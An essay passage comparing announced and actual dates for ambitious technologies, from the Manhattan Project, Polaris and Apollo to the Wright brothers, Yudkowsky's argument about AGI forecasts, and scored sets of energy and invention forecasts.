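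Error correction could close such a gap quickly. IBM notes that a logical qubit's error rate falls exponentially as more physical qubits are used to encode it. If each increase in size cut the error rate by a factor of ten, six increases would close the gap. But this works only if the physical qubits are reliable enough and the decoder can keep up with errors as they happen. Starling is also supposed to combine hundreds of chips, so the gates between chips will have to become far more reliable than 94.75%.

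Outsiders will be able to see some of this before 2029. Kookaburra should show whether IBM can store and process protected information in one module, and Cockatoo whether it can connect two. If Kookaburra is a year late, IBM will have two years left for the remaining steps instead of three. The 2029 date is also not a commitment like those NASA gives Congress. Diario TI notes that when IBM updated the roadmap in March 2026, it kept the Starling target but explicitly warned that its goals may change.

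IBM's competitor Quantinuum published a roadmap in 2024 for building a fully fault-tolerant computer by 2030, and it launched the first machine on that roadmap, the 98-qubit Helios, in 2025 as planned. Its trapped atoms run circuits more slowly than IBM's chips, so the two companies face different engineering problems, but they have chosen almost the same date. This is only weak evidence that the date is realistic, since neither company would want to tell customers that its machine will arrive years after its competitor's.

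## Did the atomic bomb, Polaris and Apollo programmes keep their dates?

People often cite the atomic bomb, the Polaris missile and the Apollo Moon landing as evidence that a sufficiently determined government can get a difficult technology by a given date. The United States gave all three high priority and spent heavily on them. Apollo met its public deadline five months early, and the first Polaris submarine went to sea years earlier than the Navy had planned. The bomb's record is harder to judge because its builders gave many dates, all in secret.

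### Estimates for the bomb

In an atomic bomb, a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction grows only if enough material is in one place, an amount called the critical mass. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that suits a bomb, and it is very hard to separate from the rest. The date of the first bomb therefore depended largely on how soon someone could build a separation plant and how much uranium-235 it had to produce.

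Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), whose scientists had begun with "more skepticism than belief", reported that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. This estimate came from Imperial Chemical Industries and assumed no major unforeseen difficulty. The committee expected the mechanism for firing two pieces of uranium together to take only one or two months to work out.

American scientists were more cautious. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years, given "all possible effort". Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, thought the American estimate might be longer than the British one because the American committee included engineers as well as physicists. But in June 1942 he and his deputy, James Conant, predicted a bomb by early 1944.

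Six months later, Bush (1942) gave the chances for three dates instead of naming one in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*. He saw an extremely small chance that production of about one bomb a month would begin before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and "a good chance" by the end of June 1945. In June 1943 he told President Roosevelt to expect a bomb in early January 1945.

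In August 1944, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the programme, the Manhattan Project, gave a later date, promising a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project. He gave Roosevelt nearly the same date in December. In April 1945 he still expected the bomb on about 1 August, as he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

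| Estimate made | By | First bomb expected | How late it was | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1941 | MAUD Committee | End of 1943 | 19 months | 1.6 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | November 1944 to November 1945 | Between 9 months late and 3 months early | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| June 1942 | Bush and Conant | Early 1944 | 16 to 19 months | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| December 1942 | Bush | By the end of June 1945 | 5 weeks | 1.04 |
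| June 1943 | Bush | Early January 1945 | 7 months | 1.4 |
| August 1944 | Groves | 1 August 1945 | 5 days | 1.01 |
| December 1944 | Groves | Early August 1945 | On time | 1.0 |
| April 1945 | Groves | About 1 August 1945 | 5 days | 1.05 |

(All rows count to 6 August 1945. The first begins in March 1941, the month that the US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives for the British report.)

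The estimates improved as the remaining work shrank, though not steadily. In the first two years they ranged from the end of 1943 to late 1945. During the last year they were accurate to within a week, and the weather may explain that gap. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* quotes an order of 25 July to attack "after about" 3 August, or as soon as weather permitted.

Much of the early uncertainty was about the critical mass. The National Academy of Sciences estimated only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kg of uranium-235. In June 1942 Bush expected to need 5 to 10 kg, but by December he thought a bomb that small would not explode and an efficient one would need about 25 kg. A plant producing 1 kg a day would take 5 to 10 days to make enough for the smaller bomb and 25 days for the larger one. By August 1944 the main uncertainty for the uranium bomb was how quickly the plants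 could produce the material.

The accuracy of Bush's December 1942 estimate depends on which page of the report one reads. The summary at the front gives the "best estimates" for the start of production as about the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. Measured against the end of 1944, the schedule ratio is 1.3 instead of a remarkably good 1.04. An official who read only the summary would have expected the bomb at least half a year too early.

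The British estimate looks better if the count starts on 28 December 1942, when Roosevelt approved money for the full-scale plants. The bomb was ready about 31 months later, slightly less than the roughly 33 months the MAUD Committee had allowed from its own report. The committee had warned that any considerable delay in deciding would delay the bomb equally. This comparison favours the estimate, however, because research had continued in the meantime and the United States spent far more than the committee had imagined.

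The public did not know about any of these dates, so none was an announced timeline. In March 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) named only five people, including Bush, who were discussing the policy. Secrecy protected the builders from public embarrassment, but they still had reasons to give optimistic dates. The officials who read the estimates also decided whether to fund the work, and a bomb that came after the war would have been much harder to justify. Bush warned that unless the project got the highest priority, delays might make it not worth continuing for use in the war.

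### How Groves kept to 1 August

Groves's factories were making two explosive materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, which forms when uranium is left in a nuclear reactor. The simpler of the two bomb designs was a gun that fired one piece of material into another to exceed the critical mass. The other, implosion, surrounded a ball of material with explosives that squeezed it until it was dense enough to explode.

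In the summer of 1944 scientists confirmed that reactor-made plutonium contained an unwanted form, plutonium-240, which releases stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, these neutrons would start the reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the plutonium would melt instead of exploding. The project abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July. Plutonium was now useful only if implosion worked, and the Department of Energy's history calls that "a long shot" at the time.

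Three weeks later, Groves therefore presented a timetable with two promises. He expected implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well, and he was more certain of a uranium gun bomb by 1 August. The implosion bomb was late. Scientists first tested one on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after the quarter ended, and the United States dropped one on Nagasaki on 9 August, which gives a ratio of about 1.12. The uranium bomb was on time because its design was simpler.

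Groves also saved time by not testing the uranium bomb. In his April memorandum, he wrote that it should be ready "without previous full scale test" and that he thought a test unnecessary. The risk was probably reasonable, because field tests of prototypes in late 1944 had eased doubts about the gun. A test would also have used scarce uranium. Groves expected only one or two more bombs of this type by the end of 1945, whereas the MAUD Committee had planned a plant that could supply three a month.

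By August 1945 bomb production had come to resemble ordinary manufacturing, with scheduled delivery dates. On 10 August Groves (1945) reported that his staff had gained four days in making the next implosion bomb. He had scheduled it for delivery after 24 August and now expected it to be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. The bomb was not used because Japan surrendered.

The last estimates were accurate, but the delay from the MAUD Committee's date of 1943 to 1945 still mattered. British and American leaders had wanted the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. A bomb delivered in 1943 would have arrived while Germany was still fighting.

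### What the money could and could not buy

The builders' cost estimates were much less accurate than their time estimates. The MAUD Committee estimated that its plant would cost about £5 million, then worth $20 million. The National Academy of Sciences expected a plant to cost $50 million to $100 million and everything else some $30 million. In December 1942 Bush raised the total to about $400 million, though he warned that nobody could calculate it even approximately. Atomic Archive puts the government's eventual investment at more than $2 billion. Bush's cost estimate was too low by a factor of five, while his best time estimate was only 4% too short. Being allowed to exceed its budget helped the project keep close to its date.

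The extra money paid for several methods at once. Bush had hoped in June 1942 to cut four methods of making the material to one or two within six months. By December he still had three and did not think it safe to drop another:

- Gas diffusion pumps a uranium gas through fine barriers thousands of times. The lighter uranium-235 passes slightly faster, so each stage leaves a little more of it.
- Electromagnetic separation fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more.
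- A reactor, then called a pile, turns ordinary uranium into plutonium.

A committee of industrial engineers thought that diffusion had the best overall chance and that the pile might be the quickest. It considered the electromagnetic method impractical at its existing output, because making 1 kg a day would take at least 22,000 separation units. The government paid for all three anyway, and the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. If the government had paid for only the engineers' first choice, it would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945.

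The builders also had enough money to overlap steps, as the COVID-19 vaccine makers later did. Engineers designed a ten-stage diffusion plant to learn how the process behaved, but Bush did not intend to wait for it before starting the full plant of 4,600 stages. If the small plant had shown that the design was wrong, much of the work on the large one would have been wasted.

But a large budget could not by itself guarantee a date. Bush wrote that without first claim on materials, equipment and staff, it was "absolutely impossible to predict" when production would begin. Money also could not remove the plutonium-240 problem. According to the Department of Energy's history, the plutonium made "at such expense and effort" would have had no place in wartime plans without a breakthrough in implosion. The government could hire more people to work on implosion, but it could not know when they would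 succeed.

### Polaris: an earlier date and a shorter range

Polaris was a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from under water, where the Soviet Union would struggle to find and destroy them. Time magazine described a plan for at least ten submarines, perhaps twenty, that could hit targets up to 1,500 miles away. The original schedule called for an interim missile by 1963 and full capability in 1965, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021).

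In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. The US Navy then accelerated Polaris, as Watson notes in an account of the Applied Physics Laboratory, which advised the programme. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the defence secretary asked for the first warheads by October 1960. On 20 July 1960 the submarine USS George Washington launched two missiles from underwater, which Brookings' *Polaris A-1 Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile* calls the first successful full-scale test of the system. The submarine went to sea with sixteen armed missiles on 15 November.

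Livermore, which designed the warhead, describes the first Polaris missile as five years ahead of the original schedule, but that compares it with the date for full capability. The 1963 date for an interim missile is a fairer baseline, and the Navy beat it by two to three years. Counting from the start of 1957, before the acceleration, the schedule ratio (actual time divided by planned time) is about 0.55 against the end of 1963 and 0.43 against the end of 1965.

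The Navy saved part of this time by accepting a less capable missile. *Briefs on Polaris*, published in the Navy's magazine *All Hands* in January 1960, gave an expected initial range of more than 1,200 nautical miles, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Polaris A1* gives about 1,000. These are roughly 1,380 and 1,150 ordinary miles, so if *Time* gave the planned range in ordinary miles, the first missile had between 77% and 92% of it.

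A shorter range makes a submarine easier to find. The area from which it can reach a given target grows with the square of the range, so at 77% of the range it has

0.77² ≈ 0.59

or about 59% of the area to hide in, and less in practice because some of that area is land. Later missiles made up the difference. When the Navy tested the A3 version, with a range of 2,500 miles, Time's *Missiles The New Improved Polaris* reported that existing submarines had missiles with a range of 1,500. Even those had to patrol narrow waters close to Europe.

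The Navy changed the submarine too. Its designers were working on a new vessel for the missiles, but according to Naval Gazing, the first could not have entered service before 1961. The Navy instead based its first missile submarines on an existing attack submarine. This trade was sensible, because a few submarines with a shorter range gave the United States a weapon that could survive a surprise attack, and the Navy could improve it later. But the system that arrived in 1960 was not the one planned for 1965.

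### Apollo: how much slack did the date contain?

President Kennedy told Congress on 25 May 1961 that the United States should land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth "before this decade is out". This was a public commitment with a clear test. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 and its crew returned on 24 July, so the programme took 98 months of the 103 available:

schedule ratio = 98 / 103 ≈ 0.95

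Someone who insists that the decade ended in December 1970 would get 0.85, but most people understood the deadline as the end of 1969.

Apollo's schedule had enough slack to survive a disaster. In January 1967 a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts, and NASA did not fly an Apollo crew until October 1968. The gap of more than 20 months was four times the margin by which Apollo met its deadline. The fire delayed the landing by less than the full 20 months because engineers kept working on the rocket and the lander, neither of which was ready in January 1967.

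There was still some slack left in 1969. Apollo 12 landed on the Moon in November, so if Apollo 11 had turned back without landing, NASA could have tried again before the end of the year. A builder that allows time for a second attempt is much more likely to meet its date, even if each attempt has the same chance of success. With an invented 70% chance per attempt, and independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

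1 − 0.3² = 0.91

NASA created some of the slack in Apollo's schedule by rearranging and combining tests. The Saturn V rocket flew with all three stages working on its first flight, in November 1967, although testing them one at a time was the more cautious method. In December 1968 the lander was not ready, so NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. Builders can add slack to a schedule during the work as well as at the start, so it is difficult to tell from the outcome alone how cautious the original date was.

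Kennedy's goal was also narrow, requiring only one landing and a safe return, not a base, a long stay or regular flights. The Apollo 11 astronauts spent less than a day on the surface, and NASA made its last crewed landing in December 1972. Because the goal was so limited, NASA did not have to lower it to meet the date, unlike the Navy with Polaris.

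## When did builders expect success much later than it came?

Chipmakers in the 1990s beat some of their roadmap dates by up to three years, but Wilbur Wright's forecast for human flight was too late by nearly half a century. By his own account, he told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in December 1903. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cites this remark and a similar one by the physicist Enrico Fermi to argue that even the people building a technology may not realize that success is near.

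### Three versions of Wilbur Wright's remark

The Wrights ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and built gliders as a hobby. In July and August 1901 they tested their second glider in North Carolina. They broke the distance record for gliding, but the wings lifted far less than they had calculated, and they went home doubting they would ever resume their experiments. Wilbur made his prediction around then. It survives in three versions, all recollections.

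The "fifty years" comes from Wilbur himself. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* dates it to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He added that the mistake had shocked him into giving up prediction. His exact words are uncertain because Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* gives a different wording and no source.

Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, without naming the document, in which he predicted that people would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered his brother saying "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" The university suggests that the prediction was exaggerated in the retelling, but *Time* prints a thousand-year version as a direct quotation from 1901.

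Wilbur's two versions agree fairly well. He was 34 that August and Orville turned 30, so fifty years was about as long as either could hope to live. A thousand years is a much stronger claim, close to never. Wilbur's versions deserve more trust because he made the prediction, though he also had a reason to tell a good story about his doubts when he accepted a medal for flying.

Flight came about 28 months after the remark, or 5% of fifty years. The remark has no schedule ratio because it was a private comment after a disappointing summer, not an announced timeline.

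The letters and diary entries in Smithsonian Education's *Research and Experiment* show that Wilbur's mood also changed quickly. In September 1900 he told his father that he had no "strong expectation" of solving the problem of flight then, or possibly ever. On 30 July 1901 his diary listed the new glider's good points, including a free flight of over 300 feet after less than an hour's practice. On 24 October he told his father he was certain that a new table of air pressures would be much more accurate than the one they had used. His estimate of when they would succeed might well have been different in July, August and October 1901.

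Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, was less gloomy that year. Introducing Wilbur's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* to a Chicago audience in September, he saw "some hope" that people would eventually fly, at least for limited purposes.

### What changed between 1901 and 1903

The Wrights had designed their gliders from published tables. The lift on a wing is roughly

lift = k × S × V² × C

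where S is the wing's area, V is the speed of the wind over it, k is the basic pressure of moving air, and C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. In 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, from 165 to 308 square feet, and the glider still lifted much less than the formula predicted. At least one of the published numbers had to be wrong.

Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, recall that recognised authorities differed by 50% even on the basic pressure. If a designer uses a value of k that is 50% too high, the wings produce only two thirds of the expected lift. Because lift grows with the square of speed, a glider meant for a 20-mile-an-hour wind then needs one of about 24.5:

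20 × √1.5 ≈ 24.5

The Wright brothers stopped relying on other people's figures and made their own measurements. They built a wind tunnel, a box in which a fan blew air past small model wings, and tabulated the pressure on nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½, which made more than 900 combinations.

The Wrights doubted their finding that a square plate produced more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, because all earlier measurements had shown the opposite. They checked it with a weather vane carrying two plates set 80 degrees apart, so that each plate would stand at 40 degrees to the wind if the vane pointed straight into it. According to the old tables, the vane should have swung back after a small turn. Instead, it turned further until the plates stood at roughly 30 and 50 degrees, as the Wrights' tables predicted, because the plate at the smaller angle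 pushed harder.

The 1901 glider had also been hard to control. To level it, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the wind at a steeper angle and, in theory, rose. In free flight that side sometimes dropped instead, because the steeper angle also increased its air resistance and slowed it. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the problem worse. In 1902 the brothers replaced it with a movable rudder that worked with the wing twisting.

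With the new tables and controls they made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902, some against winds of 36 miles an hour. They now believed they could build a successful powered machine, so Wilbur had abandoned his fifty-year estimate within about 14 months. The remaining work went unusually well. Their engine gave more power than they had planned, so they could add another 150 pounds to strengthen the machine. Their propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

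The Wright brothers still did not know whether their first attempt would succeed. In October 1903 Samuel Langley tried and failed to launch a rival machine he was building with government money. In a letter that month, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1903), Wilbur wrote that it was now the brothers' "turn to throw" and wondered how lucky they would be. On 17 December they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet.

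In 1901, Wilbur mistakenly treated unreliable tables and a control fault as signs that flight itself was far off. He had good reason to think it possible. In a 1909 deposition, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, he said that so many kinds of animal flew that it was reasonable to suppose people might too. But this didn't tell him how many obstacles remained, so he couldn't distinguish a problem that would take fifty years from one that a few months of measurement would largely solve.

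### Rutherford and Fermi

Yudkowsky's other examples concern atomic energy. He says that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed net energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933. Physicists discovered fission only in December 1938, so Rutherford must have meant the more general idea of getting useful energy by breaking up atoms.

Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists broke up atoms by bombarding them with particles, most of which missed, so they spent far more energy than they got back. A chain reaction avoids this loss because it supplies its own neutrons. Fermi's team started the first such reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark. But Rutherford had given no date and was not trying to build a power source, so his remark is weak evidence of how well builders predict their own success.

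Fermi is the better example because he later built the reactor. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years away, but says he has lost the citation. Because this second remark closely resembles Wilbur Wright's, it would be useful evidence if someone found the source, but until then it should carry very little weight.

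In the first remark, Fermi gave a probability rather than a date. Someone who is 90% confident that a thing is impossible gives it a 10% chance, and such things should happen one time in ten. Fermi's success three years later therefore does not show that his estimate was unreasonable, though people who took 90% as certainty would have been caught unprepared.

Other builders of the same technology soon made the opposite mistake, expecting success too early. In 1941, for instance, the MAUD Committee gave a date for the bomb that was 19 months too early. Physicists began to underestimate the work once they could describe a plant and estimate its output.

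### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was near before working on its safety. His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10%. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and he argues that no event before AGI will do the same for AI.

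He claims that important technologies have "very often" seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists closely involved. He thinks that builders who say "fifty years" often mean only that they do not see how to do it. They feel the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two, so their confidence does not indicate which is true.

Outsiders are in a worse position to predict success than builders, because progress depends on what the people on the leading project know. The Wrights' experience supports this. They invited everyone living within five or six miles to their first powered flight, and by Wright and Wright's count, five people came. In 1904 they invited the Dayton newspapers, but the engine failed in front of the reporters on two days, and the newspapers showed little interest when longer flights followed.

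Yudkowsky adds that researchers judge difficulty by their current tools. He estimates that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

Yudkowsky also doubts that long forecasts for AI rest on any real model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. A system reached about 70% within months, so the prediction still stood when he wrote. The silence is ambiguous, since experts may avoid a precise public prediction even when they have a reasonable idea of the answer.

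Yudkowsky's survey evidence is stronger. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI experts gave even odds of machines doing all human work within 121 years when asked about occupations, but within 44 years when asked about tasks. One of his readers pointed out that the first group had just dated a series of increasingly difficult occupations, which may have pushed their last answer later. But an estimate that can move by 77 years because of the questions before it is unreliable.

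Yudkowsky notes that people were also saying "fifty years" when flight really was decades away, and he does not claim that AGI is near whenever builders call it distant. He also says that confident predictions are rarely possible beyond a year or two. If he is right, that limit applies to a company head who confidently announces AGI in five years as much as to a professor who confidently rules it out.

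The Wright case fits only part of this argument. Wilbur's forecast two years before the flight was badly wrong, but a year before it he and Orville expected to succeed. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi, similarly, could see how to build the reactor by three months before it ran. In both cases the people doing the work could tell that success was near, although only late in the project, and few others expected it.

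### What the anecdotes can prove

People repeat Wilbur's remark because it was so wrong. A collection of such remarks is therefore weak evidence of how often builders were too pessimistic. In MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite history, having been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

Even perfect forecasters would produce some stories like Wilbur's. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, including just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, a technology with a 2% chance of arriving each year has an expected wait of fifty years, and the chance that it arrives within two is

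1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04

Among 25 such technologies, each with a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, one would probably arrive within two years and make its forecast look badly wrong. A given technology is much more likely to still be missing after fifty years (0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%) than to arrive within two, but a long wait makes a less interesting story.

People in early aviation also made the opposite error of expecting success too soon. Wright and Wright write that between 1885 and 1900 there was "high hope" that the age of flying was at hand. Hiram Maxim then gave up after spending $100,000, and Clément Ader's machine, funded by the French government, failed. After the Wrights announced their success, three leading figures in French aviation, Ernest Archdeacon, Ferdinand Ferber and the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, predicted that someone in France would surpass it within three months.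 Two years later no one there had, according to *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), a letter of 1 January. Wilbur was their competitor, however, and hardly a neutral judge.

In the same letter he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. (Ten months later, in Paris, he said he had given up predicting.) Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in a French machine. According to an editor's note to Wilbur's letter to Chanute of 16 January 1908, the Wrights had made comparable flights more than three years earlier. Wilbur could reply that those flights had not solved the problem either, because the 1904 machine sometimes rolled over in turns whatever the pilot did. He wrote in the second letter that his rivals had progressed much more slowly than people expected.

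Even though the anecdotes were selected, they can still support some arguments. Someone who says that AGI cannot come soon because leading researchers consider it distant is treating their pessimism as a guarantee, which one good counterexample can refute. Wilbur's story is such a counterexample, whichever version is correct. But Yudkowsky's "very often" is a claim about frequency, and two or three famous cases cannot support it.

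Selection can also hide pessimists. When they quit, the builders who remain are more optimistic on average than everyone who tried. The Wrights nearly gave up in 1901, and if they had, nobody would now quote Wilbur's mistaken prediction. To find out whether forecasts are more often too optimistic or too pessimistic, one needs forecasts recorded before the outcome and kept whether or not they made a good story. Some of these, including forecasts of energy costs, were too pessimistic.

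## What do complete sets of technology forecasts show?

Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the first COVID-19 vaccines are well known because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often builders finish on time. Suppose 1,000 builders announce dates and 100 meet them. If people remember half of the projects that finished on time but only one in twenty of the late ones, they will remember 50 on-time projects and 45 late ones. Judging by the remembered projects, builders would seem to meet their dates slightly more than half the time, although nine in ten missed them. People also remember spectacular failures, such as the Sydney Opera House, and a list of those would mislead in the other direction.

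Researchers have avoided this problem by scoring whole sets of forecasts, some about energy costs and others taken from long lists of predicted inventions. Many of the forecasters were not builders, so these sets are limited evidence about builders' promises.

### Forecasts of energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of predicting energy technology costs. One is to ask specialists for a central estimate and a range of likely costs. The other is to extend past data with a model. Some models extend the cost trend over time, as Moore's law does for chips, and others relate the cost of a technology to the amount installed.

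The team compared forecasts starting from various past years with actual costs in 2019. This was possible for six technologies, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. Expert and model forecasts both underestimated progress, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' medians were generally closer than the experts'.

The experts were also overconfident. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about nine in ten should have contained the actual cost. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre that took part, reports that only some of the experts' ranges contained it, and that the models' ranges did much more often. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes overconfidence as a common finding in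 reviews of expert forecasts. This matters because a minister who sees a narrow range has little reason to plan for costs outside it.

Six energy technologies are a small sample, and their results are not independent. Meng's team think costs fell faster than expected partly because governments adopted climate policies across the energy sector. If one policy change makes several technologies cheaper, forecasters who miss it will be wrong about all of them, so the six results are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

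Solar power gives the most extreme example. CleanTechnica's *Just The Facts* (2022) describes an analysis of more than 2,900 projections of how quickly solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. After ten years, that left the cost at about 20% of its 2010 level, whereas the average projection implied 77%. The error looks even larger as a date. At 2.6% a year, solar would not have become as cheap as it was in 2020 until about 2072:

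ln(0.20) / ln(0.974) ≈ 61 years

Forecasters have been slow to adjust, as the chip industry's planners were in the 1990s. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as too pessimistic, especially those for solar power and batteries.

Forecasts for nuclear power, by contrast, were too optimistic. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) notes that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Someone who looked only at solar forecasts would learn to expect technology sooner than experts predict, the opposite of what they would learn from nuclear forecasts alone. Choosing a technology because its story is striking therefore skews the conclusion, just as choosing a project because it finished on time does.

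There is a little evidence that builders are more optimistic than other experts. Verdolini (2014) found this among private-company experts estimating future solar costs, perhaps because they had seen costs fall at first hand. Tichy's surveys had also found business experts more optimistic. Since most forecasters underestimated solar, the companies' optimism probably made their estimates more accurate. But Verdolini notes that earlier research on nuclear power had not found this pattern, so one cannot apply the same correction to every industry's estimates.

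### The SunShot goal for solar power

DOE, the US energy department, set a much more ambitious date for cheap solar power than those projections implied. Its SunShot Initiative, a research programme begun under President Obama, aimed for solar electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) by 2020, without subsidies. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) declared on 12 September 2017 that large solar plants had reached that price. DOE measured progress from 2010, when the price was about 28 cents. Counting from that year, the goal took seven years instead of ten:

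schedule ratio = 7 / 10 = 0.7

To cut the price from 28 cents to 6 in ten years, DOE needed a fall of about 14% a year, more than twice as fast as the fastest of the 2,900 projections. The comparison is rough because DOE measured the price of electricity, while the projections covered the cost of installing solar power. DOE's target was therefore closer to the outcome than the projections were, though it was still too cautious.

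DOE also judged the result, through its own National Renewable Energy Laboratory. This is weaker than NASA's arrangement, where GAO checks the dates from outside, but the test was fairly strict. Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar* reports that the laboratory left out subsidies and assumed the climate of Kansas City, Missouri. Developers had already offered lower prices for individual projects, so DOE could have claimed success sooner by counting the cheapest ones. The officials who announced the result also served in a different administration from the one that set the goal.

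The goal had changed along the way, however. According to Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early*, the original goal was 6 cents for solar power, and DOE later gave homes and businesses separate, easier targets. DOE's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade* lists how far prices had fallen by 2017:

| Type of solar power | Starting price per kWh | Goal for 2020 | Price in 2017 | Share of the planned fall achieved |
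|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plants | 28 cents | 6 cents | 6 cents | 100% |
| Businesses | 40 cents | 7 cents | 11 cents | 88% |
| Homes | 52 cents | 9 cents | 16 cents | 84% |

After seven of the ten years, all three were more than 70% of the way to their goals. But only large plants had reached theirs, and DOE put that result in the title of *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017). Homeowners in 2017 still paid well over twice the original target price.

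It is also unclear how much of this DOE caused. It paid for research, but companies made and installed the panels, and DOE attributed the early finish largely to cheaper solar hardware. Manufacturers sell that hardware worldwide, so prices would probably have fallen substantially without SunShot. Meeting the goal early is better evidence that DOE judged the trend well than that it could deliver a result by a given date.

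### Lists of predicted inventions

Cost forecasts cover technologies that already exist, so researchers have used old lists of predictions to see how well people forecast new ones. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts to be good and timely. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. In computing and communications, though, about 80% of their forecasts were correct.

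Military forecasts from the 1990s did better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several authors described the weapons and equipment they expected armies to have by 2020. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy of these forecasts as "quite high". In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put it at 76% or more, depending on what counts as accurate.

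Part of the reason may be that weapons take a long time to develop. Kott writes in War on the Rocks that a major defence programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten years or more of basic science. Much of the science behind a weapon that was ready in 2020 must therefore have existed in the 1990s, when the authors made their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener, who looked 33 years ahead across every field from materials to lifestyle, did not have existing science to guide them in this way.

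Both lists are weak tests of timing, because a forecast that says only that something will exist by 2000 is equally correct whether the thing arrives in 1970 or 1999. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked at timing directly in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Similarly, the experts in the 2016 AI survey dated six milestones too early and six too late.

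This doesn't necessarily contradict Flyvbjerg's finding that most large projects run over budget, behind schedule or both. People may predict technology without much overall bias but set their own deadlines too early. A forecaster who is only predicting when others will finish has no project to get approved, and so no reason to quote the best case.

The even split could also be misleading, because predicted events that have not happened yet, like unfinished projects, have no actual date to compare with the forecast. A study that leaves them out loses some of the most optimistic forecasts, so the true balance could lean towards predicting things too early.

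Of the nine forecast features Fye's team tested, only how far ahead the forecast looked and the method used to make it had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The team concluded that quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, as in Albright's review, but the reason was not clear from the data.

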